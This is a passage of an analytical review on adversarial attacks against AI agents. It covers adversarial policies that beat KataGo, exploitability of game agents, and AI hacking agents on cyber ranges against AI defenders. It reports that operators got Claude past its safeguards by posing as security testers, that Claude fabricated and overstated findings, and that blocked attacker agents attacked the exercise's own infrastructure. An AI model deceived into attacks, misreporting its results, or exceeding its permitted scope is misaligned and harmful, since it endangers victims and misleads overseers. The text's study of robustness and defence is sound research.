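The model trained on human games looks far sounder than the others in the table. To test whether it was, Balogh and Jelasity replaced its familiar openings with random legal moves. The look-ahead opponent's success rate rose from about 39% to 67% after 10 such moves by each player, 79% after 20, and 86% after 30. They conclude that the model had learned to stay within the kinds of positions people reach, but had not learned the rules that hold in every position.

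The random opponent also improved, from 11% to 50%. Although it used no information about the model and had no goal of beating it, it did better from a strange enough position than the look-ahead opponent had done from familiar ones. A defender who can't find an agent's weak points may still gain a lot by forcing it into situations it has never encountered.

Even so, after 30 random moves each, the human-game model broke the rules less often against random play (50%) than the model trained on 10 million random games did from its own familiar openings (67%). That seems to contradict the taxi results, where random training made models robust. This may be partly because the human-game model had learned to win, and shorter games leave fewer chances for mistakes. From familiar openings, its games against the random opponent lasted about 50 moves on average, while the other model's lasted about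 107. Likewise, an agent that is good at its task can get by with a fragmented world model as long as it keeps its encounters short.

### Why search finds what chance misses

Superposition, in which a network stores features that overlap, is one explanation for why a directed search does so much more damage than chance. Suppose 100 other features overlap with the one the network needs, and each can push its reading up or down by 1. Pushes with random signs mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically about $\sqrt{100} = 10$, but someone who makes them all push the same way can shift the reading by 100. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that the theory behind this kind of storage guarantees recovery, with high probability, only when the disturbance is random. In the small networks of *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to deliberately chosen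 inputs more than tripled as superposition formed.

An attacker in those studies can adjust an input freely, but a chess player can choose only among legal moves. Nobody has shown that the look-ahead opponent works by lining up interference. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on how the network stores anything, is that an opponent who can compare more options is more likely to find one that leads to a fault.

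Suppose that a model goes wrong in 2% of the states it can reach, and that something diverts it five times. If chance picks the diversions, the probability that at least one of them lands on a fault is

$$1 - 0.98^{5} \approx 9.6\%.$$

Now let an opponent who knows where the faults are choose among three possible diversions each time. The opponent fails only if all 15 options are sound, so the probability of hitting a fault is

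$$1 - 0.98^{5\times 3} = 1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26.1\%.$$

With 30 options each time, roughly what a chess player has mid-game, it would be about 95%. The model is the same in all three cases.

The calculation assumes that faults are independent, so that each option has a 2% chance of being faulty regardless of the others. Real faults cluster, as the taxi model's did late in long trips. If the three options always lead to much the same situation, they are all sound or all faulty, and the opponent gains nothing by choosing among them. But an opponent who can plan several moves ahead may steer the model into a cluster where every option is faulty. The calculation also assumes that every fault is fatal, but an agent that notices its mistakes can recover.

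### What the opponent has to know

Before it moves, the look-ahead opponent can read the probability that the model gives to every possible reply. Few real defenders could do this, because it requires the model itself or a service that reports those probabilities. The search takes fairly little computation. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it took about 29 seconds per game on a single high-end chip, compared with 1.5 seconds for finding the lowest-ranked moves. Making the models less predictable did not help them. When they picked at random among their four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, the look-ahead opponent still beat the 10-million-game model 96% of the time, and its success against the human-game model rose from about 39% to 65%.

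An opponent who can't see the probabilities but can run the agent as often as it likes has to find failures by trial and error. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) compares two ways of doing this. One is to start the agent in random situations until it fails, which takes 10,000 runs on average if the agent fails once in 10,000. The other is to use failures recorded during the agent's training to guess which situations will make the finished version fail. Researchers have also trained opponents against Go programs by letting them play a fixed copy repeatedly. All of these methods need a copy that behaves like the agent the opponent will eventually meet, and learning from past failures also needs training records, which usually belong to the developer.

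The developer is in the best position to find an agent's faults, followed by anyone with a copy of the model. A security team that first sees an agent during an attack has neither advantage. It can put the agent in unfamiliar situations and keep it in them, which did considerable harm to the chess models, but it has to learn which situations work while the attack is under way.

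## Game-playing agents against opponents who search for their weaknesses

The chess models that failed against a look-ahead opponent were modest networks trained to continue lists of moves, so they may have failed because they weren't very good at chess. Lack of skill can't explain failures by the best Go programs, which play far better than any human and faced an opponent in every training game. These programs are therefore a good test of whether high average skill protects an agent from an opponent who searches for its weaknesses.

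### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game could continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

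The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* used a method called victim-play. A new program started with no knowledge of Go, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own side of each game. When searching ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the numbers inside the network. Because a program that loses every game learns little, it started against early versions of KataGo and gradually moved on to stronger ones.

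The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome was still open, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 rematch games.

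The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of KataGo's training budget. This attacker beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

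The second attacker beats KataGo but otherwise plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. KataGo would easily beat those amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become less common among very strong players.

### The trap

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, so both players must keep judging which groups will survive.

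The attacker leaves some stones where they look lost. KataGo surrounds them with a chain of stones that joins up in a loop, called a cyclic group. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which this started on move 74 and took more than 100 further moves. KataGo has many chances to save the group but doesn't take them. It often rates its chance of winning above 99% until one move before it loses the whole loop.

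Replanning doesn't rescue KataGo here. It replans before every move, but its own estimates tell it that all is well.

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, learned the trick from the attacking program's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The attacking program did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People who understood the trick could evidently adapt it better than the program that discovered it.

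### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions that contained cyclic groups. In an early assessment in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, wrote that the newest network had improved a lot, but mostly in positions close to the final capture. He expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions over several more networks, and until then he thought the program was "probably still quite exploitable". By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a network that used only 32 visits. After more training against the repaired networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

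*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested this defence on later networks, along with two others:

- **Practice positions.** KataGo's own method, with more than twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network had received.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.
- **A new architecture.** KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. By their estimate, it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

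New attackers beat all three.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | Cyclic | 92% | 8% |
| Practice positions | "Gift" | 91% | 6% |
| Arms race | Cyclic, small inner group | 90% | 26% |
| Arms race | Cyclic, elongated loop | 81% | under 5% |
| New architecture | Cyclic | 78% | – |

The gift attack was new. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

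The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. An attacker that beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. The elongated-loop attack's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. Heavy search wasn't a reliable defence, though, because another cyclic attacker beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The May 2024 network is the newest in these tests, so the results may not hold for the versions people use in 2026.

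Developers need little computing power to defend against an attack they already know. In the arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But each defence generalised poorly. The new cyclic attacks differed from the old ones mainly in the size of the loop and the shape of the stones inside it. A human who has learned to deal with one can deal with the others just as easily, but the networks had to learn to resist each new one almost from scratch.

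### Agents that beat the people who studied them

Two recent agents have done much better against determined humans. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes one that plays an online strategy game. Two players raise armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base, but they see only their own territory and the cells next to it. Each turn lasts half a second. The agent learned entirely by playing itself for seven days on four graphics chips.

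From April to June 2026, the researchers ran one frozen version on the game's public ladder under two accounts. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. By late September, its record was 189–67 against one of the two highest-rated humans and 32–18 against the other.

Nothing in these results suggests that anyone found a reliable trick. The player with the 67 wins, whom the community regards as the best ever, played 249 games against the agent during the two months, enough to repeat any trick that worked. After that period, the agent won five of seven games against that player and seven of eight against the other. A player with a method like Pelrine's would usually win, but no opponent who played the agent at least ten times on the ladder had a winning record. The closest won 9 games and lost 12.

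However, the ladder wasn't designed to expose weaknesses. The researchers offered no reward for finding one, and nobody trained a program to beat the agent.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) set up a harder test for Ataraxos, their agent for the board game Stratego. Each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks. The researchers told him that it wouldn't adapt to his play, so a weakness he found in one game would still be there in the next. They paid him an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He won one, drew four and lost 15. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played another 40 games against Ataraxos and won two.

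Niemeijer had even more practice in Barrage, a shorter version of the game with eight pieces per side. He first lost a 50-game series 26 to 21, with three draws, to a version of the agent that didn't search. He then played 50 games against the searching version, which chose its starting arrangements the same way and played in a similar style. Despite that experience, he lost by a wider margin, 31 to 14 with five draws.

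An earlier Stratego agent shows why opponents' knowledge matters. In 2022, DeepMind announced that its agent DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then. Those who remained didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

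Ataraxos may be hard to exploit because it is hard to predict. It draws each starting arrangement at random from a learned distribution, and its training penalised predictable play, most heavily early in training. When the researchers relaxed the penalty too quickly, the agent's play became predictable and often easy to exploit. Its unpredictable play resembles a minimax strategy, but without the guarantee of a minimum expected result against any opponent.

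Ataraxos also plays better when it doesn't rely too heavily on its model of the opponent. Its search simulates an opponent that plays as it does, and the researchers normally keep the result of the search close to the agent's learned strategy. Without that restriction, its rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below its rating with no search at all, because the search exploited quirks of the simulated opponent that real opponents don't share.

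### Ordinary strength and exploitability

Game theorists have a measure for what these contests try to find out. Let $U(x,y)$ be the average score of strategy $x$ against strategy $y$, and let $v$ be the score that the best minimax strategy guarantees. The exploitability of $x$ is how far its worst result falls below that guarantee:

$$\varepsilon(x) = v - \min_{y} U(x,y) \;\ge\; v - U(x,y') \quad \text{for any particular opponent } y'.$$

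Nobody can check every opponent in a game as large as Go, but each opponent $y'$ that is tested gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, and the players take each side equally often, then $v$ is ½. KataGo scored 0.027 against the cyclic attacker, so its exploitability was at least about 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.5. Ataraxos scored 0.85 against Niemeijer, which gives a bound of −0.35. This bound is uninformative because exploitability can't be negative. A victory over a human, however large the margin, can't show that an agent is hard to exploit, because another opponent might still exploit it.

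*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) compares two agents that play Legends of Code and Magic, a card game made for AI competitions. ByteRL, the reigning champion, picks its moves without searching. Rubin's agent guesses which cards the opponent may hold, tries out possible turns against those guesses, and picks the turn with the best average result. It beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games, so the two are almost equal in head-to-head play, but they are far apart by the other measure.

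Rubin then trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of each agent. The exploiter finished with a 90.1% win rate against ByteRL, and reached about that level within the first fifth of its training. Against the searching agent, its win rate levelled off at 61.9% when the agent considered 16 possible sets of hidden cards. The exploiter's win rate was therefore 28 percentage points higher against ByteRL, even though the two agents had each won about half of their games against each other.

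The comparison isn't exact, because the searching agent knew which cards were in the opponent's deck when it faced the exploiter but had to guess them in the even match against ByteRL. More search didn't always help, since the exploiter won 69.3% of games when the agent considered 64 sets of cards instead of 16. The figures are also lower bounds, because a better exploiter might beat the searching agent more often. Even so, a league table would not have shown the large difference between these two agents.

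Testers can also search for situations in which an agent plays badly, rather than for opponents that beat it. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a method that varies the positions of the ball and players in a football video game and keeps those in which a leading agent does much worse than some other agent would. An opponent would have to get the ball to such a position by playing, whereas a tester can place it anywhere.

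### Taking away an agent's options

A defender can sometimes take away an agent's options instead of outplaying it, as when a bank freezes an account or a system administrator revokes a permission. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies this kind of opposition in simplified poker. An attacker looks at each decision the agent faces and may delete a legal move before the agent chooses, as long as one move remains. The deletions last, unlike the overridden turns in the taxi experiment, and the agent keeps training while they are in force.

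In the largest game, with 5,531 possible decision states, the agent lost 0.09 units per hand when it had all its moves. It lost 0.63 after random deletions and 3.00 after targeted ones, a ratio of 4.8. In the smallest of the four games, the ratio was 2.2. If we compare only the losses that the deletions added, instead of total losses, the ratios are about 2.3 to 6.0.

In the smallest game, Kujur matched random deletions to targeted ones by the number of states affected, to check whether targeted attackers do more harm just because they delete more moves. The targeted deletions were still 2.24 times as harmful. They also remained more harmful than random ones when the attacker couldn't see the agent's private card, so a defender doesn't need complete information to choose deletions well.

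If the attacker leaves only the move $a_f$ in state $h$, the agent's expected loss is roughly

$$\rho(h)\left[Q(h,a^{*}) - Q(h,a_f)\right],$$

where $\rho(h)$ is how often the state comes up, $a^{*}$ is the agent's best move there and $Q$ is the expected payoff of a move. Suppose that one decision comes up in 20% of hands and that forcing it costs 3 units. Blocking it costs the agent 0.6 units per hand. Blocking a decision that comes up in 1% of hands and costs 10 units takes away only 0.1. A defender who can block only a few things should look for options that are valuable and often needed, even if others would hurt more on the rare occasions when they matter.

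The gap between targeted and random deletion was smaller outside poker. Targeted deletion was 1.9 times as harmful as random deletion in a chase on a 5×5 grid, and 1.4 times as harmful in a game about collecting resources. A fixed ban on moving up did no harm in the chase, because the agent took another route, and it helped the agent in the resource game. So an agent that copes with a permanent barrier may still lose to an opponent who decides at each step which way to block.

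Opposition can defeat an agent without exploiting any flaw in its world model if the defender controls enough of the agent's options. A driver with a perfect map can't cross a river if the police close every bridge. Kujur's agents didn't recover with further training, but this doesn't show that their world models were poor, because the attacker controlled their options at every decision. The operator of a computer platform might have that much control, but most defenders have it only at some decisions.

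### What separates the cases

The contests differed in how well the opponent could prepare.

| Agent | Opponent | Preparation | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 4,096 visits | Trained attacker | Practice against a copy, with queries to its network | 97% |
| KataGo bot | Pelrine | Study of the attacker's games | over 90% |
| ByteRL | Trained exploiter | Practice against a copy | 90% |
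| Searching card agent | Trained exploiter | Practice against a copy | 62–69% |
| Generals.io agent | Two strongest humans | 256 and 50 games | 26% and 36% |
| Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 20 games | 15% |

The agents in the top half faced either an opponent that had trained against them or a person who had learned from such an opponent. Nobody has published such an attack on either agent in the bottom half, so their good results may mean that they have no serious weakness or that nobody has looked hard enough for one.

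KataGo's history is a reason for caution. Many players, including professionals, had used it for practice and analysis since 2019, but according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, nobody was known to have exploited these weaknesses before the attackers found them. KataGo had far more exposure than a program gets from two months on a ladder or 20 games against a champion. Attackers could now test the Generals.io and Stratego programs in the same way, since the developers have published the code.

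The two agents in the bottom half might still prove harder to exploit. Both play games with hidden information, where opponents can take advantage of predictable play, so their training may remove some of the habits that an exploiter would use. The Go researchers suggested that training methods developed for Stratego and poker might be more robust than KataGo's.

Freezing an agent helps anyone searching for its flaws. All the agents in the table were frozen, so a trick that worked once kept working. Someone who lost a game of Go to a strange loop would probably watch for loops in the next one. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests defences that update an agent while an attacker is still learning to beat it. Since finding a new attack takes much more effort than learning to resist it, an agent that learned quickly from its losses could make attacks very difficult to sustain. It would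 still have to lose once to each new attack before learning from it, though, and in some conflicts the first loss might be the only one that matters.

Access to a copy made the search possible, as it did for the look-ahead opponent of the chess models. A security team without a copy is in a position like Niemeijer's or worse, because he knew he was facing a program and had 20 tries. Pelrine's games suggest that a developer could help such a team by searching its own agents for weaknesses and sharing what it learned. Pelrine beat the bot without a copy of it because someone else had already found the weakness in a related program, and the explanation was simple enough for a person to remember.

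### The blind spot as a gap in a world model

Whether KataGo's blind spot counts as a fragmented world model depends on the definition. Vafa and colleagues test whether a model can identify the legal moves after every history. KataGo would pass, because its search applies the rules of Go and tracks the stones exactly. The fault is in how its network evaluates where a position is heading. If a world model must also predict what actions lead to, as the broader definitions require, then it must predict whether a surrounded group will live, which KataGo fails to predict for groups that form a loop.

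Wu offered an explanation in a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*. To judge a group, the network has to count its liberties, and it may do so by passing a running total from stone to stone. This works on a group with ends, but on a loop the total can go around and include the same liberties twice. Wu estimated that such a method would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. He was more than 70% confident that this was roughly what was happening, and attributed it to a combination of the convolutional design and a shortage of examples.

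The vision transformer's defeat counts against the first half of that explanation, because a network with a different design had the same weakness. The shortage of examples remains plausible, since an agent that practises only against itself may seldom build the loops that would expose its mistake. If that is the cause, KataGo's case is similar to that of the taxi models trained on shortest paths, whose training data almost never included what follows a wrong turn.

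Measurements inside KataGo offer some support. The team behind the attack compared the network's activity on two boards that were identical except for one stone, which closed the loop. The activity was similar up to layer 25, then diverged sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. These results link the weakness to a particular part of the network, but don't show what that part computes.

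Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every player misjudges some positions. If every misjudgement counted as a sign of fragmentation, every agent's world model would be fragmented and the term would explain nothing. KataGo's blind spot is a stronger case than most errors because it affects a whole class of positions that amateurs handle easily, and training on examples of one kind of loop didn't prepare the network for the next kind.

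Even on that reading, KataGo doesn't fit the simple argument about opposition. Its opponents in ordinary games resist it at every move, and it beats them all. It lost because of its gap only when an opponent knew how to steer it there, and learning how took about a seventh of the computing power used to train KataGo.

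## AI agents against defended computer networks

The programs that beat KataGo could practise against a copy of it for as long as their makers wanted. People who protect computer networks can rarely practise against a copy of the intruder, but they control the network, can change it while the intruder is inside, and may need to notice the intruder only once. AI agents are now capable hackers, so security tests and real break-ins provide fairly direct evidence of how these agents cope with opposition.

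### Fixed barriers and active defenders

Researchers test hacking agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds its ranges from computers, services and weaknesses arranged so that each successful step makes the next one possible. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and must reach a final target.

A strong password may be hard to get past, but it does not change between attempts. An active defender watches for signs of an intruder and responds during the attack, for example by blocking a connection, changing passwords or disconnecting a machine. Mistakes can then alert the defender as well as waste the intruder's time.

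Suppose that an attack has $n$ steps, that the agent completes each with probability $s$, and that each step raises an alarm with probability $d$. If any alarm ends the attack, the chance of success is

$$\left[s(1-d)\right]^{n}.$$

An agent that completes a 32-step attack on an undefended network in 60% of attempts has a per-step success rate, $s$, of about 0.984. If each step also has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, the agent's overall success rate falls to about 44%. With a 5% chance, it falls to about 12%. Real defenders miss or ignore many alarms, so the actual drop may be smaller. A test range without defenders can't measure this drop because it doesn't penalise an agent for actions that would raise alarms.

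### Results without active defenders

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two cyber ranges (simulated networks built for attack exercises). One involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying the computing budget by a given factor raised their performance by a similar amount each time, with no sign of levelling off.

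Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of that model also became the first to complete the other range, Cooling Tower. The report describes these networks as undefended and cautions that the results don't show how well the models would do against defended systems in the real world. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing The Last Ones, again with no active defenders, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

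AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest one in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Range | Steps | Model | Solved | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None active |
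| The Last Ones | 32 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Cooling Tower | 7 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Zero Energy | No planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | Stronger security controls |
| Zero Energy | No planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Stronger security controls |

Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. The models therefore had to work out their own route, which is hard to do with a badly fragmented picture of the network. The result counters the suspicion that agents succeed on ranges only because someone has planted a route for them. But Zero Energy doesn't add a defender who responds to the attack, so it is mainly evidence about fixed barriers.

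AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. An attacker using the public models would have to get past those as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Some fixed barriers still stop AI agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, again without planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

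### The same attacker with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument about opposition directly by running the same attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without a defender. According to Anthropic's system card, that model solves 93% of the self-contained hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark. On eight undefended practice networks, with an hour for each, it captured 41% of the flags, the markers that prove an attacker has reached a machine.

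The researchers then added other AI agents as defenders to two of these networks. On the network of six machines, the attacker captured all six flags with no defender, four when one machine was defended, and none when every machine was defended. On the network of 30 machines, it captured 20 flags with no defender, between 18 and 21 when one machine was defended, and none when every machine was defended.

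When the defender protected a single machine and closed one entrance to the smaller network, the attacker went in through an equivalent one. It captured two fewer flags and needed 53 minutes instead of 29 to capture its first. A taxi model trained on shortest paths would probably have failed when forced to take a detour like this. Defending every machine stopped the attacker completely. This was true of both defender models, whether each machine had its own defender or one central agent protected them all.

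The researchers report one session per setting, so the results could be due to chance. Each network had one undefended session and four fully defended ones, and the attacker captured flags only in the undefended session. If defence made no difference, the probability of that pattern on both networks would be $(1/5)^2$, or 4%. This is reasonable evidence that the defenders mattered, but not that they would always win.

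The defenders also worked more by blocking access than by looking for an intruder. They finished their first round of hardening within 3 to 15 minutes, whereas an attacker facing no defender had needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag. On the larger network, the defenders made every server unreachable. The score counts only flags, so a defender loses no points for cutting off ordinary users along with the intruder. A real company couldn't cut off its customers for long.

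*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) penalises defenders for disrupting their own network. Over 134 episodes against an automated attacker, the defender that best limited damage from attacks also incurred the highest penalties for its own actions. A variant of it had the best overall score, mainly because it disabled fewer machines. The best defence for a working network may therefore give an attacker more room than one that does best in a test that counts only attack damage.

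### Larger networks and longer attacks

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two professional training ranges, one modelled on a company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. It had a full description of the network and administrator passwords for its machines, while the attacker had to discover the network. The table shows how many machines the attacker fully controlled.

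| Network | Defender | Duration | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None, first session | 5 h 04 min | 6 |
| Company | None, second session | 4 h 11 min | 11 |
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h 09 min | 6 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 |
| Two organisations | None, several sessions | about 48 h in total | 16 |
| Two organisations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 |
| Two organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 |

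On the company network, the attacker won against both defenders. As a defender, Claude Opus 4.6 changed the passwords of the main accounts and blocked the attacker's address, but it neglected its own monitoring system, which let the attacker recover the new passwords. A changed password is a lasting obstacle, while the taxi experiment overrode only single turns. The attacker needed about three times as long as in its best undefended session, but it adapted and took control of the company's central account system.

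The researchers present the drop from 11 machines to six as an effect of the defender. However, the first undefended session also ended with six, after some workstations crashed. With so few sessions, the number of machines is weak evidence that the defender made a difference, and the longer duration is better evidence.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better at defending the two organisations. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the next six hours trying and failing to get round the block. This is the study's clearest case of an active defender noticing an AI agent and shutting it out.

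The comparison with the undefended sessions overstates the defender's effect, though. Without opposition, the attacker took about 48 hours to take over this network, while the defended session ended after less than seven. The attacker had taken only three machines in its first undefended session, which lasted a little over four hours, so the fair comparison is closer to three machines against zero than to 16 against zero.

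The other defender, alias2-mini, achieved the same score, mostly because strong passwords and limits on repeated logins were already in place when it arrived. It contributed little itself. It set up some of its protections on its own machine instead of the ones under attack, and it monitored the inside of the network while the attacker was still at the edge. A study that recorded only whether a defender was present would have wrongly attributed the score to alias2-mini.

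Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, also makes alias2-mini, so it has an interest in that model's results. No clean comparison exists yet. One would need many sessions of equal length, a defender without a head start, a score that counts disruption to ordinary users, and tests against human defenders as well.

### Contests and defences aimed at AI attackers

Attack-and-defence contests are more even because each side protects its own machines while attacking the other's. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems competed against each other and repaired their own software during the contest. More recently, Balassone and colleagues had language-model agents attack and defend at the same time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that the agents were not significantly better at one than at the other.

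That finding doesn't establish that attack and defence are equally easy, since a small study can miss a real difference. It also doesn't show how much better the attackers would have done without opposition. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who include Balassone, expect defence to keep pace because both sides benefit when models improve. This assumes that defenders adopt the new models and use them competently. On the practice networks, at least, even a weak model could defend competently. As an attacker, alias2-mini captured no flags, but as a defender of those networks it stopped Claude Opus 4.6 as completely as another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 did.

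The defenders described so far would have taken much the same measures against a human intruder. In 2024, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues built a defence that specifically targets the weaknesses of AI attackers, so it is closer to an adversarial detour than ordinary security measures are. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, reports that the defence succeeded in disrupting attacks 90% of the time overall, without access to the attackers' internals. This is the best support in computer security for the idea that knowing an agent's flaws makes it much easier to stop. But the agents this defence defeated are now several generations old, and the survey describes work on active defence with AI agents as still preliminary.

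### Why the attackers failed

If fragmented world models were the main reason for these failures, the attackers should have misunderstood the networks or kept trying routes that no longer existed. The study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues has one fairly good example, from a session without a defender. On the network of 30 machines, the attacker never discovered the connection to the part that held the databases, so its model of the network was incomplete and it missed ten flags. When the researchers put a defender on one of the databases, the attacker scored the same because it never reached that database.

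The failures under full defence look different, because even a perfect map of the network doesn't help if every server is unreachable. In the session with the two organisations, the attacker recognised the block and kept changing its approach. Blocked attackers in earlier trials had searched too widely for other routes, even attacking the computers that ran the exercise until the researchers explicitly told them to leave those alone.

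The defender, alias2-mini, made the most obvious errors about a network. It had the full network description but still guarded the wrong places. On the company network, it locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour and could do nothing more. The paper compares such oversights with those of human security teams. They matter for the argument because an attacker with an incomplete map can win if the defender uses a complete one badly.

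Skill and budget explain many of the remaining failures. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor solved it every time. In AISI's tests on the earlier ranges, agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected that more would have helped. According to The Decoder, such a test costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the cheapest open model it lists. At those prices, an attacker can afford many failed attempts if nobody reacts.

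Bad luck explains other low scores. On another practice network, eight of ten sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 captured one flag or none because connections dropped or software stopped responding. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the model couldn't navigate the network.

These explanations are based on records of the agents' actions, which, as with the taxi models, can't always show whether an agent had a bad world model or used a good one badly. But closed routes explain the blocked attackers' behaviour better than confusion does.

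### A state-backed campaign that used Claude

Real networks are not designed to give attackers a fair test, and opposition may come from an unexpected source. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

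Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking into it. They had persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms testing defences. Their software recorded the progress of each attack and carried that record between sessions, so the campaign didn't depend on Claude's own memory.

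Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. These errors about the state of the attack didn't require an opponent, and an agent that based its next steps on them would make further mistakes. The operators had to check every claimed result, which limited the damage but slowed the campaign. Anthropic considered such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The unaided successes on Zero Energy a year later indicate that newer models can overcome this obstacle, at least on a simulated network.

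The low number of confirmed intrusions doesn't necessarily mean that the targets' defences worked, because Anthropic doesn't explain why the other attempts failed or whether the targets' security teams noticed them. Some of the 30 targets may have had strong fixed barriers, and the group may have lost interest in others.

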